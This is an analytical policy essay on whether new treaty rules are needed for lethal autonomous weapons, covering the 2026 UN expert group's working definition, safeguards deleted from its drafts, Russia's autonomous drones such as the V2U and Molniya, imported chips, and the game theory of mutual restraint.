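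Supporters of a treaty therefore have a better case on attacks whose legality is unclear than on obviously reckless ones. Existing law also has no express standard for human control or for how predictable a weapon must be. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgement, while the United States denies this. When states disagree about what the law requires, other governments can't infer much about how an army will use its drones from a promise to obey the law.

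The ICRC's proposed treaty would settle both cases by allowing autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This rule would be clear, but it could lead to more civilian deaths, because an army that could not send the drone to the front might shell the area instead. A treaty could avoid this by allowing some civilian presence under certain conditions, but that would bring back some of the judgement the rule was meant to remove.

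States could also clarify the law without a treaty, for example by agreeing on guidelines for cases like these. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed government representatives from every UN regional group and found that states are weighing more options than the public debate over a binding instrument suggests. Guidelines would partly address the complaint that the law is unclear, and Russia could accept them without giving up its position. But they would not bind states that disagreed with them. They also would not satisfy the ICRC (2026), which wrote in an August advocacy paper that existing law "does not provide all the answers".

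### Who is responsible for a mistake

Both sides agree that people and states are responsible for an unlawful strike, but they disagree about whether existing law makes it possible to identify the responsible person after a drone error.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if no one intended the harm. Convicting a person of a war crime is more difficult, because a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge. Consider three commanders who send the drone into the town:

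- The first knows how few of the vehicles are military and understands the error rates.
- The second relies on a recent report, now out of date, that the town is full of enemy troops.
- The third reads that the drone is "95% accurate" and concludes that only one target in twenty will be civilian.

The same 49 vehicles would have been hit in all three cases. A prosecutor could make a strong case against the first commander if there was proof of what she knew. The second made an honest mistake and, if she checked as far as she could, probably broke no rule. The third may have been careless, but she misunderstood the figure in a very common way, and a court might not find that she meant to attack civilians.

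The rules on command responsibility do not easily fill this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which cover failures to act and require commanders to prevent and punish violations by people under their command. Unlike a human subordinate, a drone cannot disobey an order or face punishment. The same work points out that an autonomous system may operate without communications and act faster than a commander can intervene. The commander could then meet her duties only by setting suitable limits beforehand.

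Russia's side can reasonably answer that the difficulty of proving intent is a weakness of war crimes law in general. A pilot who mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or a gunner who receives the wrong coordinates, usually commits no crime. Humanitarian law has never treated every fatal error as a crime, so it would be odd to demand that it do so only for autonomous weapons.

But with a drone, no one may have looked at the bus. Investigators can ask a pilot what she saw and why she fired. If a drone searched for the target itself, they may have only the launch order and whatever its sensors recorded, and a drone that explodes on its target can destroy those records. The army may also use many such drones where it would otherwise need many pilots, each of whom could have noticed that something was wrong.

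A treaty with fixed limits would make some violations easier to prove. If it banned the use of target-searching drones in towns, an investigator could compare the launch order with a map instead of reconstructing what the commander expected. But the investigator would still need access to the order, and states would have to make the violation a crime in their own law. Without inspection, the government whose forces carried out the attack would control most of the evidence, as it does now.

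Doubts about accountability are a reason for clear limits and good records, but they do not prove that a treaty is necessary. The ICRC's paper does not cover accountability, so its legal case for new rules does not depend on those doubts.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

States have written specific rules for earlier weapons even though general rules already applied to them. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most useful comparison, because the experts whose work led to it disagreed about whether the general rules were enough.

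*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how the protocol came about. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers as weapons against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At the last one, participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but the vast majority recommended a specific rule.

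Opponents argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Many governments were simply reluctant to add to humanitarian law. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a new protocol. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but its objection alone could have blocked it.

Two products then made the danger harder to dismiss. In the spring a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September the Defense Department renounced the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations on a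 ban. The Convention's parties adopted the protocol on 13 October. It entered into force in July 1998, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

This history is a good answer to the claim that general law makes a specific rule unnecessary. The parties banned the weapon without first settling whether it was already illegal, and without waiting for armies to blind large numbers of soldiers. It also shows that the consensus rule does not always prevent a treaty, since domestic pressure changed the main opponent's position within months.

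But blinding lasers were much easier to give up than autonomous weapons would be. The protocol that banned them left armies free to use other lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. Autonomous weapons are useful against many kinds of target, and armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships. A blinding laser also causes the same injury wherever a soldier uses it, while the harm from a drone that searches for targets depends heavily on where it is and what it is looking for. The laser protocol supports having a specific treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is a poor model for the treaty's rules.

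Mines, which the ICRC calls rudimentary autonomous weapons, are a closer match. In 1907, states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless when the user loses control of them. That rule is much like the limits on time and control that treaty supporters now want for drones. The Convention's parties restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most states went further in 1997 and banned anti-personnel mines, but Russia could point out that by then there was overwhelming evidence of harm.

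### Evidence that could settle the question

The disagreement about what existing law requires is fairly easy to test. Governments could give the same cases to military lawyers from several countries and ask each of them separately whether launching the weapon was lawful and what limits they would set. They could take the cases from a collection that UNIDIR launched in July, which examines compliance with humanitarian law in realistic operations, according to *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

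If Russian, American, Indian and Austrian lawyers largely agreed, even about the attack near the front, Russia's case that existing law is enough would be considerably stronger. If they agreed only about the town, states would have good reason to clarify how the law applies to the other cases, in a treaty or guidelines. States could take part in the exercise without disclosing how their weapons work, so secrecy would be a weak excuse for refusing.

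Governments would have to be more open to provide evidence about their weapons reviews. They could publish how many autonomous weapons they had rejected or restricted, and what kinds of conditions they had attached, without releasing technical data. A record of refusals and limits would support the claim that reviews work. If a government had approved every weapon without conditions, others would want an explanation.

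The most useful evidence would come from the battlefield. Researchers would need to know what autonomous weapons hit, what else was nearby, and how often human operators made mistakes in similar places. Test-range results would not be enough, even if they were good, because the share of wrong targets depends on the surroundings. Investigations of unlawful strikes could also show whether anyone was held responsible. Repeated findings of violations for which no person or state had to answer would be evidence of the kind of gap that Russia says nobody has demonstrated.

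Armies that use the weapons would hold most of these records. Russia asks supporters of a treaty for convincing grounds, but some of the best evidence for or against new rules would be in the files of Russia and other governments that oppose such rules.

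## Whether the weapons are defined well enough to regulate

The expert group's report of 4 September 2026 contains the working definition that Russia had said since 2018 was missing, and Russia joined the consensus on it. That agreement had looked doubtful a year earlier, when Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition and human control as the main disagreements and thought the group might fail to settle them. If rules were premature because a definition was missing, Russia now has less reason to wait. How much less depends on how well the definition classifies real weapons and how clear the rest of the report is.

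### The working definition

Paragraph 25 of the report covers weapons that can find, choose and kill a target by themselves. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this wording a "working characterization", which leaves states more room to revise it than a formal definition would. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, gives the most detailed analysis of the wording.

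The weapon is defined as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". This covers a searching drone with a camera, a computer and a warhead, as well as a launcher that takes its targets from a radar several kilometres away. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The two operate together, but they are not functionally integrated because the battery can fire without the data.

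A delegate quoted in a United Nations transcript suggested the new phrase as simpler wording, and the chair said it meant the same as the old one. Sari is not convinced that they are equivalent. In a military network, any of several sensors may find a target and any of several launchers may attack it, so nobody can say in advance which pieces will make up the weapon. A state might then have to conduct an Article 36 review of equipment that is not a weapon.

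The combination must also be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target"; the December draft said "can identify, select, and engage". Identifying a target means recognising that an object matches a target profile, selecting means choosing it for attack, and engaging means attacking it. States deleted "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari. Sari would leave the word out because people always do part of the identifying before launch, when they build the target profile. A government could use this to claim that its drone is not autonomous.

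A weapon still falls within the report's definition if an operator sets a class of targets or their characteristics. Paragraph 25 therefore covers Israel's Harpy, which carries a library of radar signals that people have chosen. The Harpy circles over an area, compares the signals it detects with the library, dives at a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Russia's 2024 definition might not have covered it, because that definition required the operator to have no involvement at all.

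The attack must happen "in a way that results in loss of life". This keeps the disputed idea of lethality but has little effect, because the word "capable" applies here too, so a system only has to be able to kill. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated this reading for the record on the last afternoon and added that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. States had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them. A drone that can kill people is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon even when its operator uses it only against empty trucks.

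Finally, the weapon must act "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Launching the weapon and setting its search area do not count as intervention, but approving each attack does, so the definition leaves out a good deal of military AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that an earlier draft would not cover software that helps people choose targets, and the final wording does not seem to either. The Washington Post has reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If people approved those strikes, even after only a brief look, paragraph 25 does not apply to the chatbot.

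### A ship's missile defences

Many warships carry guns that can defend them automatically. Radar tracks approaching objects, a computer picks the most dangerous one, and the gun fires unless the sailor watching it steps in. The gun therefore attacks without human intervention.

The gun's usual target is a missile with nobody on board. But if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, it can kill, so paragraph 25 covers it even if it only ever fires at missiles. Its defensive purpose makes no difference, and switching it to manual may not either, since it can still work automatically. A system that can destroy only small rockets is harder to classify, because falling debris might kill someone and the phrase "results in loss of life" does not specify that the person killed must be the target.

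In 2018 Russia objected to any definition that would cover the highly automated systems armies already use, but it has now accepted one that appears to cover them. It may be relying on a reservation in the same paragraph as the definition, which leaves future understandings open. The December version of that reservation included the words "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and ship defences would be an obvious candidate for exclusion.

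### A drone that locks on after launch

An operator can use such a drone in several ways. She can fly it until its camera shows a tank, mark that tank and let the drone finish the attack. She can find a column of tanks on a surveillance image and send the drone to hit any tank in that column. Or she can launch it into an area with instructions to attack any tank it finds.

The chair's explanation places the column outside the definition and the area inside it. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the drone decides which members to attack, the definition covers the drone. The Pentagon's directive draws a similar but less precise boundary around semi-autonomous weapons, which include some "fire and forget" missiles according to the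 Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023).

One drone may be able to do all of these things. If weapons are classified by capability, the drone is an autonomous weapon even when the operator marks a single tank on her screen. If the classification depends on whether she chose the target, the same drone is autonomous on some flights and not on others. The chair said the provisions have to be read together, but that does not settle which test applies. It is also unclear whether a homing drone is already "capable" of searching if it needs only a software update to do so.

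### What changed between the drafts

The chair circulated a new draft on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft report on 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session's opening. He sent states further suggestions on 11 August. UNODA's document list (2026) lists a revised draft report from 3 September, the day before the group adopted the final report.

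*UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which Human Rights Watch published three days after the official adoption date, lists what states removed at the end. Together with the drafts and the chair's summary, the list shows how the main provisions changed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate", to ensure compliance with international law | At a level that suits the context and the weapon | Required for compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict |
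| Predictability and reliability | Users should be able to anticipate and control the effects | Main functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four terms gone; users must be able to understand the expected effects |
| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard" for it | Mentioned | Gone |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Mentioned | References gone |

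The requirement of human control remained, though its wording may have changed. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but both the chair and Turkey's delegate spoke of "control and human judgement" when summarising the report. In the newer order, "human" no longer clearly describes the control, which better fits Russia's statement that an "upper-level control system" could exercise control instead of an operator. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the result as requiring human control.

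The December draft did not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable", though it prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Anticipating a weapon's effects is the commander's task, and she may do it well even if the weapon is unreliable. For example, she may know that her drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in twenty for a military one, and so anticipate the harm quite accurately. Without the four terms, the report still contains requirements for the people who use a weapon but hardly any for the weapon itself. Losing traceability also matters after a strike, when investigators need to reconstruct why the drone attacked.

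The deleted ethics clause was fairly weak. It used the word "should", and was only half a sentence about the chain of command. The change in scope is harder to judge. Human Rights Watch says states narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law alone, but the chair described the control requirement as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include the human rights law Russia wanted to keep out.

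At least one provision seems to have become stronger. The December draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. By the last afternoon, the paragraph on reviews was one of those that said "must", a word Turkey had a reservation about. Russia had no obvious reason to object, since Article 36 already required it to conduct such reviews.

### The Washington Post's account

On 26 September the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had stripped safeguards from the text on the final day. It cited documents it had seen and three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not respond to its requests for comment. The Ukrainian news site NV and the Indian news agency IANS, in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relayed the details.

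| The Post's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The two delegations worked on the text for roughly 15 hours, behind closed doors | No formal session that morning, a short one in the afternoon, and an end after midnight |
| They removed "predictable" and "reliable" | Both words are in the June text, and Human Rights Watch confirms they are gone |
| They removed a duty to consider ethics | The December draft has the clause, and Human Rights Watch confirms it is gone |
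| They removed a human check of AI-identified targets before an attack | No such requirement in the December draft, and Human Rights Watch does not list it |
| The United States and Russia were responsible | Human Rights Watch names both, but as two of several states |
| Each brought about ten lawyers | None |

The reported timing is well supported. The chair suspended the formal meeting on Friday afternoon, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegates to return at 19:30. They finished early on Saturday, although the report is dated Friday. IANS reports that officials asked civil society observers to leave, so campaigners did not see the last changes. Closed drafting is common at this stage of a negotiation and does not show bad faith.

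The evidence about who made the changes is weaker. The drafts show which words were deleted but not who objected to them. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States by name almost three weeks before the Post did. But it campaigns for a treaty, and the Post quotes one of its officials, so the two accounts may share sources. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought far-reaching changes "at last minute". The best support for the Post's account comes from the states' own records. Russia had rejected all four deleted terms in 2025 and opposed bringing in ethics in June 2026, and the United States had argued that existing law does not require human control as such. These records make it very likely that Russia took part in the deletions and probable that the United States did, but they do not show which delegation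 removed which phrase.

The claim about checking targets comes from the Post's sources, and there is reason to doubt it as reported. If a person had to check every target before every attack, no weapon could lawfully attack without human intervention. That would have banned everything paragraph 25 covers, which the leading supporters of a two-tier treaty do not want. The closest wording in the December and June drafts calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human" within the chain of command. The Post may have simplified that clause, or described a narrower provision added in August or September.

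The clause was ambiguous in any case. The Lieber Institute article says it could mean that a person must answer for the legal assessment while a machine does some of the work, or that a person must make the whole assessment. Sari thinks only the first, milder reading is tenable. The duty to verify that a target is military applies to the particular object under attack. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that nobody can finish that check when launching a drone that searches for its target, because the drone has not yet found the object.

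Something therefore has to complete the check after launch. The drone could hand the decision back to an operator, but that is slow and loses most of the advantage of autonomy. It could make the decision itself, but Sari thinks current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk, but it would then miss many lawful targets. The Red Cross would object that the commander must judge every possible strike before launch and should not launch if she cannot. Sari replies that a strict version of that rule would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the Red Cross does not claim.

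If he is right, the deletion that sounds most alarming in the Post's account may be the least important, because a treaty that permits some autonomous weapons could not have reserved every check for a person. But predictability and reliability were also deleted, and those were the conditions under which a commander could reasonably leave part of the check to the machine.

### What states said about the result

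Postnikov's remark that the report took full account of Russia's priorities is believable, since most of the known deletions match earlier Russian objections. But Russia did not get everything, because the definition is much broader than its own and the text still has prohibitions and a requirement of control.

Russia accepted the report without changing its policy. The following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it. Without saying that states still lacked a definition, he added that Russia's position on regulation "remains unchanged" and that the expert group should stay a forum for discussion.

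The chair called the same report "a monumental result" but also part of a process that would continue. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should go on, but neither recommendation mentioned a treaty. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations but wanted negotiations on a protocol to start from it. It warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve none of the remaining issues. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the results but did not say whether it should be a mandate to negotiate.

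Campaigners made a similar compromise. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to adopt the existing draft or a stronger one, and said anything weaker would undo their progress. The states adopted a weaker text, and on 7 September Human Rights Watch called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Calling it insufficient would probably have helped the states that wanted to keep talking rather than negotiate.

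Turkey recorded the most detailed reservations, shortly before the adoption. Besides its points about "must", it said that paragraph 25 only describes the weapons and that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. It also reserved the right to let weapons act on their own within limits a person had authorised beforehand, including to protect themselves. On that reading, a drone sent to find tanks might also attack an air-defence gun that threatened it, if its instructions allowed self-protection. Other states do not have to accept Turkey's reading, but it shows that a government could join the consensus while holding that the text requires nothing new.

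### Whether rules are still premature

The working definition removes the part of Russia's objection to starting negotiations that concerns the meaning of "autonomous weapon", but not its objection to an immediate ban.

If a treaty banned every weapon that paragraph 25 covers, the borderline cases would matter a great deal. Navies might have to give up defences against missiles, and armies might lose homing drones because the same software can also search for targets. No responsible government would accept such a ban before it was clear which weapons it covered. Postnikov has a point here, but the leading supporters of a treaty are not proposing a ban that broad.

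A two-tier treaty can work with a broad and slightly imprecise definition, because most of the weapons it covers would remain legal. A ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching the ship would easily meet a limit on area, and so would a drone sent after one marked tank. States could later exempt these weapons if they decided that no limits were needed. The prohibited tier would need separate tests, such as whether users can anticipate a weapon's effects, and those tests would not depend on exactly which weapons paragraph 25 covers.

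States also need less agreement to begin negotiating than to finish. Automated Decision Research reports that the 42 countries that offered to negotiate in September 2025 called the draft of that time "a work in progress". Its definition was less settled than the present one. The open questions are mostly choices for states to make, such as whether to exempt ship defences, and states are more likely to make them when drafting a rule that depends on the answer. Russia could fairly worry that a provisional definition would become treaty language before its problems were solved, but under the consensus rule it could still object to the finished text.

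Postnikov's demand for a definition of artificial intelligence is not much of an obstacle either, since paragraph 25 does not use the term.

The claim that rules are premature has more substance when applied to "control", which is still poorly defined. States agree that control is needed but not on how much, at what stage or by whom. Predictability and reliability would have given the term some content, though "adequately predictable" is itself vague, as Russia could point out. Treaty supporters propose fixed limits on targets, time and area, which are more precise, but Russia objects to making them compulsory, and no definition will resolve that objection.

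## Russia's own autonomous weapons and its military interest

Critics say Russia opposes compulsory limits on autonomous weapons because it is building the weapons they would restrict, and its objection may have little to do with definitions or law. Hiebert calls it "magical thinking" to expect military powers to give up technology that serves them. Postnikov says most of the countries calling for a ban have no serious programmes to lose. Russia does have such programmes, although most of the drones in the best-documented ones still need a person to pick the target. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who can examine the wreckage but have an interest in making Russian weapons look bad.

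### Drones that a person still aims

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), written for the Washington research institute CSIS, surveys Russia's work on drone autonomy. It draws on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

The Molniya is a cheap homing drone that Russia uses in large numbers. Once an operator locks it on to a target, its software follows the target as a moving shape that stands out from the background. The software does not identify the shape, so it would follow a bus just as it would a troop carrier. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of one Molniya version and about 400 Lancet drones, which cost at least ten times as much each.

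The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles before it strikes. Its maker, ZALA Aero, advertises better target recognition and says Lancets have hit fast naval drones. People on the ground choose the target, but one operator said in an interview that an AI feature takes over in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a strike on a naval drone told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

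The Orion, a much larger drone, shows why critics can't rely on Russian manufacturers' advertising as proof of autonomy. Its maker, Kronshtadt, promoted AI assistance for operators, as well as swarms of up to ten small drones that would divide tasks among themselves. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found no sign of the advanced computing that such functions usually need, and Bondar found no evidence that the swarms had reached the battlefield. By August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

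### Drones that seem to choose their own targets

The V2U is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous Russian weapon. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia has used it in groups of two to about six. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no means of contacting an operator. Nobody could have approved or cancelled their attacks after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

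The missing modem is good evidence that no person intervened, but it does not show that the drone chose its target, since a drone without a radio could also fly to a fixed point. The evidence that the V2U chooses targets comes from its computer, software and behaviour. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months had modems, so an operator could have redirected those seven. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the drone's abilities depend on how well its makers trained the software. Armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise.

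A strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times attributed it to an experimental version of the Molniya drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, says the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They found that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of them transmitting, and that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Because the drone's computer was not encrypted, the experts could read which kinds of target its software recognised. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks something to hit there, such as a propane tank.

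Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones from the attacks, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) thought the strike might be the first time Russia had used a drone that relied entirely on AI to choose its target. It may not have been the first, because Bondar had linked the V2U to civilian casualties three months earlier.

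Whether the drone was autonomous under the Geneva definition depends on what counts as the target. If the operator chose the petrol station and the drone only chose which part of it to hit, a person selected the target, but if the drone was searching for any propane tank near the end of its route, it selected the target itself. The strike is also an awkward example for supporters of a treaty, because if the station was a civilian object, whoever programmed the route had already broken existing law by choosing it. Supporters would have a stronger case if the station was supplying an army, since the dispute would then be about whether the operator could foresee who would be standing beside the tanks.

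Russia's long-range Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* cites a Ukrainian military official who said that one Shahed variant identifies targets on its own. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. However, "autonomous guidance" can also mean only that a drone navigates without satellites, so the phrase does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets.

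| Weapon | What the machine does | What a person does | Who established it | Claimed but not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Molniya | Follows a target after lock-on | Picks the target | Bondar, mainly from Russian media | – |
| Lancet | May refine the final approach | Picks the target | Bondar, from the maker, an operator and Ukrainian specialists | AI-guided hits on fast boats |
| Orion | Gives the operator some help | Pilots the drone | Ukrainian specialists, from wreckage | Swarms |
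| V2U | Probably searches for and selects targets | Plans the mission and launches | Ukrainian military intelligence | Group decisions about whom to attack |
| Experimental Molniya | Probably picks an object at its destination | Picks the destination | Ukrainian investigators | – |
| Geran | Navigates; some may recognise targets | Sends it to an area or target | Ukrainian officials and analysts | Choosing its own targets |

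### Ground vehicles and the new drone force

All four of Bondar's case studies concern aircraft, and ground robots are weaker evidence of autonomy. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. But in an operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered Ukraine's robots by remote control. A Russian vehicle with nobody on board may also have an operator a few kilometres away.

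Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces are stronger evidence of demand for drones than of autonomy. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced the new branch in December 2024, and Russia set it up in 2025 around Rubicon, an elite unit that fights and trains others. President Putin appointed General Denis Lyamin to command the branch in August 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reported in November that the branch was still expanding.

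Belousov has claimed that the new troops are three times as effective as conventional units, according to Sputnik International's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026). His deputy said the armed forces had trained more than 8,000 drone operators in the first half of 2026, Sputnik's Serbian edition reported. Neither official figure shows that drones are choosing their own targets, and the army probably expects to need human operators for some time if it is training so many.

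### Jamming and the shortage of operators

Jamming is the main military reason for autonomy. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine have been increasingly interested in drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, when too many drones were losing contact with their operators before reaching a target. In June 2025 the institute judged that these drones still relied on people to distinguish targets.

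Homing helps against jamming only once the operator has found a target. If jamming cuts the video feed earlier, she has nothing to lock on to. A fibre-optic cable avoids this, but it is heavy and reduces the drone's range and payload. A drone that searches for targets on its own needs neither a cable nor a signal, so an army that first wanted drones to withstand jamming in the last few seconds of flight has a reason to automate the search as well.

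A drone without a radio link cannot receive an order to stop, even if its operator learns that an ambulance has driven into the area. If the Ukrainian findings about the later V2Us are right, no operator could switch them off after launch. The drones would meet the condition Russia set out at the UN only if each drone's own computer counted as the "upper-level control system", and that reading would make the condition a very weak safeguard.

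Skilled operators are also scarce. According to Bondar, some Russian contract soldiers receive only three weeks of training before they go to the front. A Russian government programme lists the shortage of trained technical staff as a bottleneck. Homing lets a less skilled operator hit a moving vehicle. Drones that search for targets themselves would save more labour, because a crew could launch several without guiding each one.

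Each side's success gives the other more reason to automate its drones. Rubicon's crews hunt the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone units depend on, and a drone that flies without a link to an operator does not need this equipment after launch.

### Imported chips

Russia's autonomous drones depend on foreign electronics. Bondar searched a Ukrainian database of parts recovered from Russian drones and identified 705 that could support onboard AI.

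| Type of part | Number identified | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the 705 parts. The figures are based on where the manufacturers have their headquarters, not on who sold the parts to Russia, and Bondar calls China the main channel through which Western chips still reach Russia. A drone with a processor was not necessarily autonomous, since many ordinary functions need one.

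The small Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost only a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can find them on resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it makes the modules for students, developers and startups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export rules.

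More than four years of wartime sanctions have not stopped Russia from getting foreign electronics for its drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in one new model. Governments that cannot get a treaty could tighten controls on chips, which could raise the cost of the drones and slow production. But these controls would not distinguish between a drone that searches for people in a town and one that homes in on a marked tank, as a treaty could.

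### Restraint when a rival may not reciprocate

Postnikov's appeal to "legitimate defence interests" rests on the serious argument that a state which gives up a useful weapon loses if its rival keeps it. The values in the table below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is for State A.

| | State B restrains itself | State B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
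| **State A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. A is better off deploying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in Spain.

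In the war, both armies have reason to fear being the only one to hold back from using autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report, which it stresses is unconfirmed, that drones tested by Ukrainian forces around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar. If it is true, Ukraine used such a weapon about a year before it captured the first V2Us known to have modems. Ukraine has also been testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times. Russia can therefore argue that its restraint would have been one-sided. Ukraine has a stronger case for the same argument because it is defending itself against an invasion.

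Even imperfect verification can change the result if it makes cheating worse than complying. Suppose both states have agreed to hold back, and A considers cheating. If B does not notice, A gets 4. If B does, it deploys too, and both get 2. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so A does better to keep it if *p* is above one half.

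The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the advantage cheating would bring. If undetected cheating were worth 10 because it could decide a war, A would keep the agreement only if the chance of detection exceeded seven in eight. B must also be able to respond in time. A state that needed two years to build its own drones could lose the war before it could carry out its threat to retaliate.

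Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify. Inspectors could count the drones in a warehouse but could not tell which ones would search for targets after the next software update. Wreckage can reveal more, but the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia did so only because the drone's computer was unencrypted, and Russia could encrypt the next batch.

Limits on where armies use the drones would be easier to check than a ban on possession, because investigators would know where a strike had happened and could look for signs that the drone had no operator. A treaty could also let a party suspend certain limits if its enemy broke them. That would reduce the disadvantage of complying when the enemy did not, but civilians would lose the protection of those limits when one army broke them. States might prefer to keep the rules on attacks near civilians unconditional and allow only the others to be suspended.

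Verification does not make a ban more appealing to a government that would rather have both sides deploy autonomous weapons than neither. A government might prefer this if its army is outnumbered or if it expects to build better drones than its enemy. Verification is also not always essential. A government may prefer that neither side have a weapon, even to having it alone, if the weapon kills the government's own troops or armed groups soon copy it.

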